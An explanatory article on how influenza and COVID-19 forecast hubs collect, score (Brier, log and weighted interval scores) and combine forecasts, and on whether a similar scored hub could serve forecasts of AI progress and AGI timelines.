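# Forecast hubs for AI progress: what the scored record of influenza and COVID-19 forecasting shows

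## What a forecast hub is and how AI progress is forecast today

A forecast hub is a shared public repository to which many teams send forecasts of the same quantities, in one format and on a fixed schedule. The hub's organizers combine the forecasts into one and score every team once the outcome is known. Epidemiologists have forecast influenza this way since 2013 and COVID-19 since 2020. Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) have no shared repository. They appear in surveys, on forecasting websites, in technical reports and in essays, and few have ever been scored.

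### One week in a hub

FluSight, the influenza hub of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), runs from about November to May. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026* set one main target for that season: the weekly number of hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza, for the whole country, each state, Washington DC and Puerto Rico. In a hub, a "target" includes both the quantity to be forecast and the data source that will determine its value. Here the source was the National Healthcare Safety Network, to which US hospitals must report their admissions every week.

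On Wednesday, 10 December 2025, new hospital data came out, covering the period through Saturday, 6 December. Teams had until 11 pm Eastern time that Wednesday to submit forecasts. Each file carried a reference date of 13 December, the Saturday after the deadline, and could contain forecasts for the week ending that day and for the three weeks after it. A forecast's horizon is the time between making the forecast and the date it refers to. FluSight numbers its horizons 0 to 3, counting in weeks from the reference date. Because the latest data end a week before that date, these horizons are one to four weeks past the last known figure.

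Teams send more than a best guess. For each place and horizon they send a list of quantiles, values paired with the chance that the outcome will turn out no higher. Here are some rows, slightly simplified, that a team at the University of Massachusetts Amherst submitted in October 2023:

| Reference date | Target | Horizon | Place | Week ending | Quantile | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Oct 2023 | weekly flu admissions | 0 | Alabama | 14 Oct 2023 | 0.01 | 0 |
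| 14 Oct 2023 | weekly flu admissions | 0 | Alabama | 14 Oct 2023 | 0.025 | 1.6 |
| 14 Oct 2023 | weekly flu admissions | 0 | Alabama | 14 Oct 2023 | 0.05 | 5.6 |
| 14 Oct 2023 | weekly flu admissions | 0 | Alabama | 14 Oct 2023 | 0.1 | 10.1 |

The last row means that the team predicted a 10% chance that Alabama's hospitals would admit ten or fewer flu patients that week. The full list continues up to the high quantiles, and any matching pair of them makes a prediction interval. For example, the outcome should fall between the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles 95% of the time. Because all teams use the same format, a program can read any team's file and compare it with the others, whatever method the team used.

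The files go into a repository on GitHub, a website for sharing code and data. Cramer, Huang and colleagues stress in *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (2022) that anyone can verify when each forecast became public, so the American COVID-19 hub also serves as an independent register. This makes the forecasts prospective, meaning that they carry a date from before anyone could know the outcome. For example, CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) of 30 November gives a range of 10,900 to 41,400 flu admissions for the week ending 12 December. If the true figure turns out to be 50,000, nobody can leave the forecast out of the record or quietly widen its range.

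After the deadline, the organisers combine all the eligible forecasts into one, called the ensemble. For a given place and horizon, one of the COVID-19 hub's ensembles took the median of all the teams' 0.05 quantiles, then did the same for each of the other quantiles. According to CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025), 30 groups contributed 38 forecasts to the December 2025 round, and the ensemble forecast was 5,400 to 26,800 national admissions in the week ending 27 December.

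Hospitals reported 33,301 admissions that week, according to CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report*, so the ensemble's range was too low. Eleven months later, the count fell within the range. On 11 November, CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) used 46 forecasts from 36 groups to give a range of 8,300 to 34,400 for the week ending 28 November. The count was 17,955, according to Endemicity's *Influenza* (2026), a page that tracks the same CDC data. The ranges in all three examples are wide. The top is roughly four to five times the bottom, even though hospitals count admissions every week and the forecasts extend only about three weeks beyond the last data point.

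One miss and one hit are almost no evidence of how good FluSight is. Its value as evidence comes from the number of forecasts it collects. The 2025–26 season had 27 planned rounds, so a team that filled in all 53 places and all four horizons would have made 5,724 forecasts of the main target alone. Those forecasts cover about 1,590 distinct outcomes, since teams forecast each week in several rounds. The outcomes aren't independent either, because flu tends to rise and fall in many states at once. Still, there are enough forecasts to distinguish a good forecaster from a lucky one, at least for seasons like that one.

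CDC scores the forecasts after the season ends. Its *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* mainly uses a penalty called the weighted interval score, and also reports coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside the stated intervals. CDC compares the penalty with that of a baseline, a simple rule that a forecast has to beat to be credited with skill. The COVID-19 hub's baseline took the latest observed value as its central guess and got its spread from past week-to-week changes.

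Scoring also requires deciding what happened, which forecasters call the resolution. For flu admissions this mostly means looking up a number, but CDC treats its weekly figures as preliminary, and at the December 2025 round more than half of the states and territories had fewer than 80% of their hospitals reporting for the latest week. Resolution is harder for the US SARS-CoV-2 Variant Nowcast Hub, where teams estimate what share of infections each variant of the COVID-19 virus accounts for. The list of variants changes from week to week, and scientists sometimes split an old variant in two after the forecasts are in. MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues describe how the hub handles this in *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026). Every Monday a program picks up to nine common variants by a published rule and groups the rest as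 "other". Ninety days after each round, the organisers sort the virus sequences using the classification as it stood on the day of the forecast, so teams don't lose points when the categories change later.

### From a flu contest to shared software

FluSight began as a competition. CDC says it launched the "Predict the Influenza Season Challenge" in 2013 to get academic and private researchers to forecast the 2013–14 season. The agency has worked with outside teams each flu season since, and roughly 30 contributed each week in 2025–26.

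Influenza forecasters have not had one continuous target, even though the disease has a century of medical statistics behind it. Before the pandemic, teams forecast outpatient visits for "influenza-like illness", meaning fever plus a cough or sore throat. COVID-19 causes the same symptoms and also changed where people went for care, so that series became hard to interpret. CDC switched to laboratory-confirmed hospital admissions during the 2021–22 season, when reporting them became mandatory (Borchering, Biggerstaff and colleagues, *Responding to the Return of Influenza in the United States*, 2024). *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) therefore analyses six seasons of outpatient illness and four of hospital admissions, with a gap in 2020–21.

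The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub opened in April 2020, a few weeks into the American epidemic. CDC ran it with a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst that had worked on FluSight since 2016, and the hub was modeled on FluSight, according to *Citing the Forecast Hub*. Fewer than ten models took part in the first weeks. For the first month, the hub's staff downloaded forecasts from the teams' own websites and converted them by hand or script into the common format. From May 2020 the teams had to do the conversion themselves. By 3 May 2022, Cramer and colleagues report, the hub held 92,426,015 predictions in 6,633 files from 110 models. Each prediction is a single number, such as one quantile for one county and one week. A full forecast could contain up to 23 of them, so the number of full forecasts is much smaller, though still in the millions.

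The entry rules help to explain the growth. Any team could join if it used the right format, attached a short description of its method and chose a licence for its data. The organisers did not inspect code or restrict what information a model could use, and relied on the scores to separate strong models from weak ones.

Europe followed in 2023, when the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control launched RespiCast, covering influenza-like illness and acute respiratory infections in 26 countries at horizons of one to four weeks. According to *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025), its baseline is again the last observed value carried forward. A new hub now has little to design from scratch, because Hubverse, a shared set of data standards and software, supplies the table layout and the tools for checking and reading files.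 Hubverse's documentation uses FluSight submissions as its worked example. CDC's hubs for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) all collect quantile forecasts of weekly admissions over the same horizons, and according to the *RSV Forecast Hub*, the plan was for all three to share a Wednesday deadline, so a team that has built a system for one disease can enter the other two with little extra work.

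### Forecasts and scenario projections

The forecasts discussed so far are statements about what will happen. Epidemiologists distinguish them from scenario projections, which describe what would happen if certain assumptions held. For the 2022–23 flu season, CDC worked with a separate group, the Scenario Modeling Hub, on four scenarios that combined higher or lower vaccine impact with different levels of existing immunity. Borchering and colleagues explain that forecasting alone is unsuitable for longer periods because too much depends on interventions and conditions that nobody can foresee.

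The drawback is that projections are much harder to score than forecasts. At most one of the four scenarios will resemble the actual season, so the other three go untested. If the closest one misses, the fault may lie with the model or with the assumptions, and the outcome alone is not enough to determine which. A forecast that misses can't be excused this way. The distinction matters for AI because many of the best-known statements about its future look ten or twenty years ahead and rest on assumptions about investment, regulation and the supply of chips. Some of them are really projections, even when they name a year.

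### How people forecast AI progress

Most public attention goes to timelines for artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AGI timeline is a probability distribution over when AI will match or exceed people at most work, though the exact definition of AGI varies among forecasters. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main methods of producing these forecasts. Each method shares some features with a forecast hub.

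Expert surveys put the same questions to many researchers at once, which gives them a common format and a clear date, but they lack a target that data could settle. In the large survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median year for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The same group of experts gave answers 69 years apart to two questions that a casual reader might think were the same. Changing the wording while keeping the same definition can move the answer by another ten to fifteen years. Surveys also come at long intervals, and a respondent who answers once and never hears back does not build up the full track record of scores, including misses, that a FluSight team has after a single winter.

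Forecasting platforms come closest to a hub. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter probabilities on posted questions, every forecast has a date and every question has written rules for its resolution. Prediction markets are similar, but traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. Platforms differ from a hub in how regularly they collect forecasts and how often they repeat a question. The Metaculus question *What proportions of influenza A subtype sequences will CDC report* (2025) opened on 27 June 2025 and was due to close on 30 April 2026 and resolve ten days later. It drew 24 forecasters and ended with the H3N2 subtype at 86.62%. It covered one season and was settled once, while FluSight was running 27 rounds on its main target. People on a platform also choose which questions to answer and when to update, so two forecasters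 may hardly overlap, and their raw scores are hard to compare. Platforms usually don't score a simple rule such as "the trend continues" alongside the human forecasts, so a good score may only show that the question was easy.

Trend extrapolation takes a measured quantity and projects its past trend forward. The quantity may be the computing power used in training, a score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems), or the time horizon estimated by the research organisation METR. That time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%, which is a different use of "horizon" from the forecaster's. Compute-based models are more elaborate and project hardware, investment and training runs forward to estimate when a system of a given ability becomes feasible. Such work often has a more precise target than a survey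 does, but authors choose their own measure, starting date and curve, publish when they please, and follow no common rule that requires them to report later how accurate the projection was. A hub would use "the trend continues" as its baseline, but in AI forecasting it is frequently the main forecast, and nobody has set a simpler baseline to compare it with.

Written scenarios describe how the coming years might unfold, month by month or year by year. They can connect technical, economic and political events, which a list of quantiles can't. Sarma and colleagues propose that governments use AGI forecasts in a similar way, to decide which futures to prepare for. Scenarios are the type of forecast least like a hub's. One may contain dozens of dated claims, but it rarely gives a probability for each, and someone has to extract the claims later and decide what would have counted as correct. Doing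 this after the events leaves a lot of room to judge the scenario generously or harshly.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration, meaning whether events that people call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. This lack is unavoidable for AGI itself as long as forecasters still treat its arrival as a future event. It is less severe for narrower questions, such as next year's benchmark scores, where some forecasts have resolved and some have been scored.

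Researchers also study how well AI systems forecast, a separate subject that is easily confused with forecasting AI progress. For example, a team named Google Science AI entered a model in the December 2025 FluSight round. Its scores would show how well that model predicts flu admissions, but they wouldn't directly show how fast AI will improve. The two subjects overlap on the question of when an AI system will beat the best human forecasters, which a hub with both AI and human entrants could settle.

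## How forecasts are scored and combined

Once a hub's organisers know the outcome, they score each forecast, and any claim about a team's skill rests on those scores. They therefore need a scoring rule that gives forecasters no incentive to misreport what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually hold. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

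### Yes-or-no questions

Many reasonable-looking rules fail this test. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the penalty is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. If the forecaster reports 70%, the penalty is 0.3 if the event happens and 0.7 if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Reporting 100% lowers the expected penalty to 0.30. The forecaster therefore does best by claiming to be certain, as does anyone who thinks the event is slightly more likely than not.

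Squaring the gap solves the problem. The result is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 or 0. The same forecaster now expects a penalty of 0.21 from reporting 70%, 0.22 from reporting 60% and 0.30 from reporting 100%, so honesty wins. The other common rule is the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With a minus sign in front it becomes a penalty, like the Brier score:

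| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Log score (as a penalty) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

The log score and the Brier score differ mainly in how they penalise confident mistakes. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) explains that the log score penalises overconfidence much more harshly than underconfidence, while the Brier score penalises the two about equally. Under the log score, one forecast of 0% for something that then happens ruins a forecaster's average permanently, however many later forecasts succeed. That penalty is reasonable if somebody might have staked everything on the 0%, but harsh if the forecaster just mistyped.

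Neither score means much by itself. Answering 50% to every question gives a Brier score of 0.25. If only one question in ten resolves as yes, answering 10% to every question gives 0.09, which looks excellent but requires only knowing the base rate.

Through the 2018–19 season, CDC scored FluSight with an improper variant of the log score. Teams spread their probability over bins, such as the possible peak weeks. To give credit for being close, CDC added up the probability in the correct bin and its neighbours before taking the logarithm. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* gives the formula with one neighbour on each side. A team might believe that the peak has a 50% chance of falling in week 10 and a 25% chance each of falling in weeks 9 and 11. If it reports this honestly, it gets credit for a probability of 1 when the peak comes in week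 10, but only 0.75 when it comes in week 9 or 11. If it puts 100% on week 10, it gets full credit in all three cases. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts* acknowledges that teams seeking the highest score had a reason to alter their forecasts, but says that the group of teams it describes did not. CDC began counting only the correct bin in 2019–20, according to *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*.

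### The weighted interval score

The COVID-19 hub could not easily use bins, because weekly deaths ranged from zero in some places to thousands in others and nobody knew in advance where to set useful boundaries, so teams submitted quantiles. The log score can't be calculated from quantiles alone. It requires the probability at the exact outcome, which the organisers would have to guess for outcomes beyond the outermost quantiles. With a 98% interval as the widest and more than 50 locations, even a perfect forecaster should expect about one outcome a week to fall outside it. Hubs adopted the weighted interval score (WIS), which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) set out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting from wastewater, calls the WIS the de facto standard in the field.

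Its building block is the interval score. Take an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α, so that α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. The penalty is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (l − y, if y is below l) + (2/α) × (y − u, if y is above u)

The first term is the width of the interval, which always counts against the team. The other two apply only when the outcome falls outside the interval, and they grow with the distance of the miss. Each unit of distance adds 40 to the penalty for a 95% interval but only 4 for a 50% interval, because the team expressed less confidence that the 50% interval would contain the outcome.

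Those multipliers make the score proper. Raising the upper end of a 95% interval by one unit always adds 1 to the penalty, and subtracts 40 if the outcome is still above it. The change therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as the team thinks the chance of such an outcome is more than 1 in 40, or 2.5%. A team minimizes its expected penalty by setting the upper end where it sees a 2.5% chance of a higher outcome, which is the 0.975 quantile the hub asked for. The same argument applies to the lower end and to every other interval.

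The WIS combines several intervals with the median, m. With K intervals, it is

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + the sum over all intervals of (α/2) × IS] ÷ (K + ½)

Suppose a team forecasts a median of 60 hospital admissions, with a 50% interval of 50 to 70 and a 95% interval of 35 to 85. The outcome is 72.6, which might be an average over several days.

| Part of the forecast | Penalty | Weight | Contribution |
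|---|---|---|---|
| Median 60 | 12.6 | 0.5 | 6.30 |
| 50% interval, 50–70 | 20 + 4 × 2.6 = 30.4 | 0.25 | 7.60 |
| 95% interval, 35–85 | 50 | 0.025 | 1.25 |
| Sum | | | 15.15 |

Dividing 15.15 by 2.5 gives a WIS of 6.06, of which 2.50 comes from the widths of the intervals and 3.56 from forecasting too low. Hubs often report this split because it shows whether a team's intervals are too wide or its forecasts are consistently too high or too low.

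A second team has the same median but more confidence, with a 50% interval of 57 to 63 and a 95% interval of 52 to 68. Its interval widths add only 0.76 to its score, but its misses add 8.20, for a WIS of 8.96. Had the outcome been 60, the wide forecast would have scored 2.5 and the narrow one 0.76. The narrow forecast scores better for any outcome within about 7.35 of the median and worse for anything further away, so which team was wiser depends on how often outcomes land that close, and one outcome can't show that.

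The WIS is in the same units as the target, here admissions. If a team gives only a single number, its WIS is the absolute error, which would be 12.6 in this example. The COVID-19 hub used the median and 11 intervals, from 10% to 98%. With that many intervals, the WIS is very close to the continuous ranked probability score, a standard measure that uses the whole distribution. The formula does not depend on how a team made its forecast, and *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* applies it to forecasts that people made by judgement.

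The log score and the WIS can rank the same forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts, one centred on 60 and the other on 80 with a somewhat smaller spread. The outcome is 190, far above both. The first forecast gets the better log score because its fatter tail puts slightly more probability on 190. The second gets the better WIS, 87.8 against 103.9, because it was closer. Bracher and colleagues argue that a hospital needs the closer forecast, since a manager preparing for its 95% quantile would have had 128 beds instead of 118. They concede that the log score may suit cases where a single badly misguided forecast would be very harmful.

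### Coverage

About 95% of outcomes should fall inside a team's 95% intervals, and about half inside its 50% intervals. Lower coverage means the team was overconfident, and higher coverage means its intervals were wider than necessary.

Coverage is much easier to explain to a health official than the weighted interval score (WIS), but it isn't a proper score and a team could game it. A team that submitted nineteen intervals from zero to a billion, plus one absurdly narrow one, would get 95% coverage while providing no information. Forecasters therefore aim for the narrowest intervals that are still calibrated. The WIS combines interval width and misses into one number, so a team can do well on coverage and badly on WIS, or the reverse.

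Models in the COVID-19 hub with good coverage did not always have low error. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, evaluated 28 models of weekly deaths. The 95% intervals of epiforecasts-ensemble1 contained 87% of outcomes, better than most, yet its error was more than three times the baseline's. USC-SI_kJalpha had 95% intervals that contained only 52% of outcomes, but its error was 25% lower than the baseline's. This is possible because coverage counts all misses equally, however large. A model can have poor coverage because its intervals are slightly too narrow around good central estimates, and WIS penalizes that only modestly. Still, anyone who planned around USC-SI_kJalpha's 95% intervals would have seen outcomes fall outside them almost half the time.

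### Comparing teams that forecast different things

Teams join late, skip weeks and leave out states, so the organisers can't compare them fairly by averaging each team's WIS. Suppose the baseline scores 10 in a quiet week and 100 in a surge. Team A forecasts only the quiet week and scores 12. Team B forecasts both and scores 8 and 80. The averages are 12 for team A, 44 for team B and 55 for the baseline. Team A has the best average, although it scored worse than both of the others in the only week it entered.

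Hubs correct for this with relative WIS, which Bosse and colleagues describe as a pairwise tournament. It works as follows:

1. For each pair of models, keep only the forecasts that both of them made, and divide one model's mean WIS by the other's. Team A against the baseline is 12/10 = 1.2, team A against team B is 12/8 = 1.5, and team B against the baseline is 44/55 = 0.8.
2. For each model, take the geometric mean of its ratios with all the models, counting its ratio with itself as 1. That means multiplying the ratios together and, with three models, taking the cube root.
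3. Divide each result by the baseline's, so that the baseline gets exactly 1.

Team A's final score is 1.2, which means 20% more error than the baseline, and team B's is 0.8, which means 20% less. In this simple example, comparing each team directly with the baseline would give the same result. Real baselines are easier to beat on some targets than others, and including the other models in the comparison adjusts for that.

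The adjustment does little for a team that has very few forecasts in common with the others. Bosse and colleagues advise comparing only teams that made at least half of the possible forecasts. Cramer and colleagues required eligible forecasts in 47 of 79 weeks, which may have excluded some good models that entered late. Statistical tests of whether one model beat another tend to find differences too easily, because a team that forecasts poorly one week usually does so in many states at once.

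Gneiting and Raftery point out that dividing a proper score by a reference forecast's score generally makes it improper. For the Brier score, the advantage a forecaster could gain by misreporting their beliefs becomes negligible as the number of independent questions grows. A flu team with thousands of forecasts can ignore the problem, but it might matter in a contest with a dozen questions. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) still defends such ratios as far easier to interpret than raw scores, except for the log score, where it says they make no sense.

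Another way to score a mix of question types is to count wins. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) compares AI forecasting systems question by question, using the Brier score for multiple-choice questions and the WIS for numeric ones, and gives the better system one point. This puts both kinds of question on one scale but ignores the margins, so a system that wins six questions narrowly and loses four by wide margins comes out ahead. Any contest in which only first place counts has the same weakness. Under a proper score, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, but someone who only wants to finish first among 40 entrants may do better with a bold forecast that will usually fail.

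### Scoring on a log scale

Because the WIS is in the units of the target, forecasts of large counts dominate the average. California in a surge counts for far more than Vermont in a quiet month. Bracher and colleagues think this is right, because forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should score worse than forecasting 2 when 4 occur.

*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) argues for also scoring the logarithms of forecasts and outcomes. If the outcome is 400, forecasts of 200 and 800 have absolute errors of 200 and 400, but on a log scale both have an error of 0.69, because each is wrong by a factor of two. Epidemics grow and shrink by multiplication, so the error on the log scale is the error in the forecast growth rate multiplied by the length of the forecast. On the ordinary scale, a team that overestimates the growth rate gets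 a bigger penalty than one that underestimates it by the same amount.

Taking logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before computing the WIS keeps the score proper, but taking the logarithm of the WIS itself does not. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, the second method gave overconfident models the best scores. Since zero has no logarithm, the usual remedy is to add 1 to all values first, which barely affects large counts but does affect scores for small ones.

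Whether a model beats the baseline can depend on the scale used for scoring. According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, the model JHU_IDD-CovidSP had a relative WIS of 1.88 on raw counts in the 2022–23 season, the worst of all 18 models. On the log scale its relative WIS was 0.82, well ahead of the baseline. Presumably its worst misses came where the counts were high. The top five models were the same on both scales. Anyone scoring forecasts of METR's time horizon would also have to choose a scale, because an error of one hour is serious for an AI system with a two-hour horizon and trivial for one with a fifty-hour horizon. The scale has to be chosen before the results come in, or people will be tempted to pick the one on which they did well.

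### Ways of combining forecasts

The simplest ensemble takes the mean of the teams' values at each quantile, but one extreme value can pull the mean far from the rest. If three teams put their 0.975 quantile at 80, 85 and 400, the mean is 188 and the median is 85. The COVID-19 hub's main ensemble used the mean for its first few weeks and switched to the median in July 2020.

The main alternative is to average probabilities instead of quantiles, which is called a linear pool. If one bell-shaped forecast is centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and another is centred on 120 with a standard deviation of 5, averaging their quantiles gives a bell centred on 110 with a standard deviation of 7.5. The linear pool is also centred on 110, but it has two humps and a standard deviation of 12.7 because it keeps the disagreement between the forecasts. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026),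 in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, explain that averaging quantiles makes sense if the forecasts are noisy estimates of one true distribution, while pooling makes sense if they are rival accounts of the future and one of them may be right.

The first assumption is often plausible for flu admissions two weeks ahead, but less so for AGI timelines. If one person expects AGI around 2030 and another around 2060, averaging their quantiles gives a distribution centred on 2045, a date that both may consider unlikely.

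An ensemble can also give more weight to teams with better past scores. Taylor and Taylor (2022), in *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality*, test a method in which a team's weight is proportional to (1/S)^λ, where S is its average past interval score and λ is a number the organisers choose. If two teams have past scores of 50 and 100, the better team (50) gets two thirds of the weight when λ is 1 and four fifths when λ is 2. The weights become equal as λ approaches zero, and the team with the best record gets nearly all the weight when λ is very large.

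Weights based on past scores require a record of earlier forecasts, but teams join and leave. Taylor and Taylor used at least ten weeks of past data, and gave any team with fewer than five past forecasts the average score of the others. When records are short, much of the difference between teams' scores is due to luck, so weighting by past scores mostly favors teams that were lucky.

### What averaging guarantees

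Averaging has one advantage that is a matter of arithmetic. Bracher and colleagues show that the WIS is an average of separate penalties, one for each quantile. Each penalty is zero if the quantile equals the outcome and rises in a straight line on either side, usually more steeply on one side than the other. Its graph is a lopsided V. For any curve of this shape, the height at the average of several points is never more than the average of their heights. So for each quantile, the penalty for the mean of the teams' values is no greater than the mean of their penalties. Adding up over the quantiles gives

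WIS of the averaged forecast ≤ average of the members' WIS

This holds for every outcome, however bad the members are. For example, averaging the wide and narrow invented forecasts from earlier gives a median of 60, a 50% interval of 53.5 to 66.5 and a 95% interval of 43.5 to 76.5. With an outcome of 72.6, the ensemble's WIS is 6.59. The members score 6.06 and 8.96, so the ensemble does better than their average of 7.51 but worse than the better member.

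The whole gain of 0.92 from averaging comes from the 0.975 quantile, which the narrow forecast put at 68 and the wide one at 85. The outcome, 72.6, fell between the two. At every other quantile, both forecasts were too low or both were too high, so averaging them gained nothing.

An ensemble can beat all of its members when they miss in opposite directions. Suppose the wide forecast is paired with one that has the same interval widths but a median of 80. The second forecast scores 3.98, and the average of the two, centred on 70, scores 3.02.

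The same reasoning covers yes-or-no questions. If two people give probabilities of 60% and 90% to an event that happens, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. Their average forecast of 75% scores 0.0625. The gain of 0.0225 equals the variance of their two probabilities, so the more people disagree, the more averaging their forecasts improves on their average score.

The guarantee does not apply to the median. If three teams forecast 0, 10 and 10 and the outcome is 0, the median is off by 10, while the three forecasts are off by 6.7 on average. Organisers who choose the median accept this risk to protect against entries like the 400 above.

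An averaged forecast is guaranteed to score at least as well as its members do on average, but that means little if most members are worse than the baseline. The guarantee is most useful when nobody can tell in advance which forecaster will do best, because the averaged forecast does at least as well as picking one at random would on average. Ensembles aren't guaranteed to do better than that, but for disease forecasts they usually have.

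### Why shared errors do not cancel

People often explain the success of crowds by saying that individual errors cancel out. That is true only of the part of the errors that people don't share. Suppose n forecasters each have an error with variance σ², and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors is nσ² from the individual terms plus n(n − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

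variance = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As n grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks to nothing and the first doesn't change. This table shows the standard deviation of the average error when each forecaster's own is 10:

| Correlation of errors | 1 forecaster | 5 forecasters | 30 forecasters | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 7.7 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
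| 0.8 | 10 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 8.9 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, thirty forecasters are worth slightly less than two independent ones. This calculation assumes that errors average zero over time. If all the forecasters are biased in the same direction by the same amount, the ensemble has the same bias.

Correlated errors are hard to avoid when forecasters use the same evidence. Of the 28 models that Cramer and colleagues evaluated, 24 used reported case counts as an input, so a fault in the case data could cause errors in nearly all of them at once. People who forecast AI progress likewise tend to read the same benchmark results and the same few reports.

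The best forecaster to add to an ensemble is therefore not always the most accurate one. Suppose one forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 10. Adding an equally good forecaster whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the first's reduces the standard deviation of their average error to 9.7. Adding a worse forecaster instead, with a standard deviation of 12 but uncorrelated errors, reduces it to 7.8. Kim, Shandross and colleagues' *modelimportance* (2026) provides software that measures a model's contribution, which can be negative, by recomputing the ensemble without that model and checking how much the score changes.

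Correlated errors also make agreement a poor guide to accuracy. The variance among forecasters reflects only the errors they don't share, and its expected value is σ² × (1 − ρ), where σ is the typical size of an individual error and ρ is the correlation between forecasters' errors. With a correlation of 0.8 and individual errors of 10, thirty forecasters would typically differ from their own average by about 4.5, while that average would typically miss the truth by about 9, twice as much.

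## Three views on copying the hub for AI

AI forecasters who read the same reports can agree closely and still all be wrong, so someone has to check their forecasts against outcomes. People disagree about whether that requires a hub like FluSight. Some think the field needs a scored record of short-run forecasts and want to start collecting one. Others doubt that AI benchmarks are stable enough to score forecasts against and would fix the benchmarks first. A third group thinks good scores on next year's questions don't show that a forecaster's AGI timeline is reliable, and would use long-range forecasts mainly as scenarios for planning. These views overlap, and RAND's 2026 report supports parts of the first and third.

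### Start scoring now

Since nobody can score AGI forecasts yet, Sarma and colleagues conclude in the RAND report that the field should measure accuracy on smaller questions that resolve sooner, and they propose frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. Organisers would standardise the wording and the resolution rules, and would track machine learning researchers, prediction markets and superforecasters separately. (Superforecasters are people selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments.)

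Their template is a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Systematic scoring let the organisers identify people and methods that did much better than baselines and give them more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks by more than domain experts did. This suggests that AI needs a record of its own and that asking the winners of earlier tournaments would not be enough. Carlini (2024) argues in *You should forecast the future of AI* that people should write their forecasts down, because it is hard to remember what one used to think impossible and many people with confident opinions about AI would have been just as confident five years earlier.

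Scoring would also provide some of the scrutiny that AGI models lack. Sarma and colleagues complain that the influential models come from single teams or individuals, and that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce them or check them for coding errors. The COVID-19 hub could use scores to identify weak models, but a model that forecasts only AGI gets no scores. Sarma and colleagues therefore also recommend replication and "red-team" exercises, in which reviewers try to break a forecast's assumptions. They want institutions independent of the AI companies to do this work.

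Parts of the infrastructure already exist. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, runs a yearly survey with AI Digest on benchmark scores, company revenues and public opinion. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the 2025 round drew 413 forecasters. The operation is still small. The staff member who ruled on outcomes and chose the scoring method also entered forecasts, and stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason. The Forecasting Research Institute puts new questions to a standing panel of experts and superforecasters every month. Its researchers look forward to finding the most accurate panelists "to see what they believe about other topics", according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

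In *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026) think the main obstacle is money. Economists who answer a survey lose nothing if they are wrong, so few do the detailed work a good forecast requires. Fradkin and colleagues want AI companies and donors to subsidise markets on AI capabilities, employment and wages, with contracts running one, two and five years. The sponsor would pay traders to post offers so that others have someone to trade with, but traders would still risk their own money. Five-year contracts are the hardest to sustain because traders could earn interest on their money elsewhere. A Metaculus employee replied in the comments that the site's Labor Automation Forecasting Hub already offers $30,000 in prizes for accuracy and pays a team of professional forecasters.

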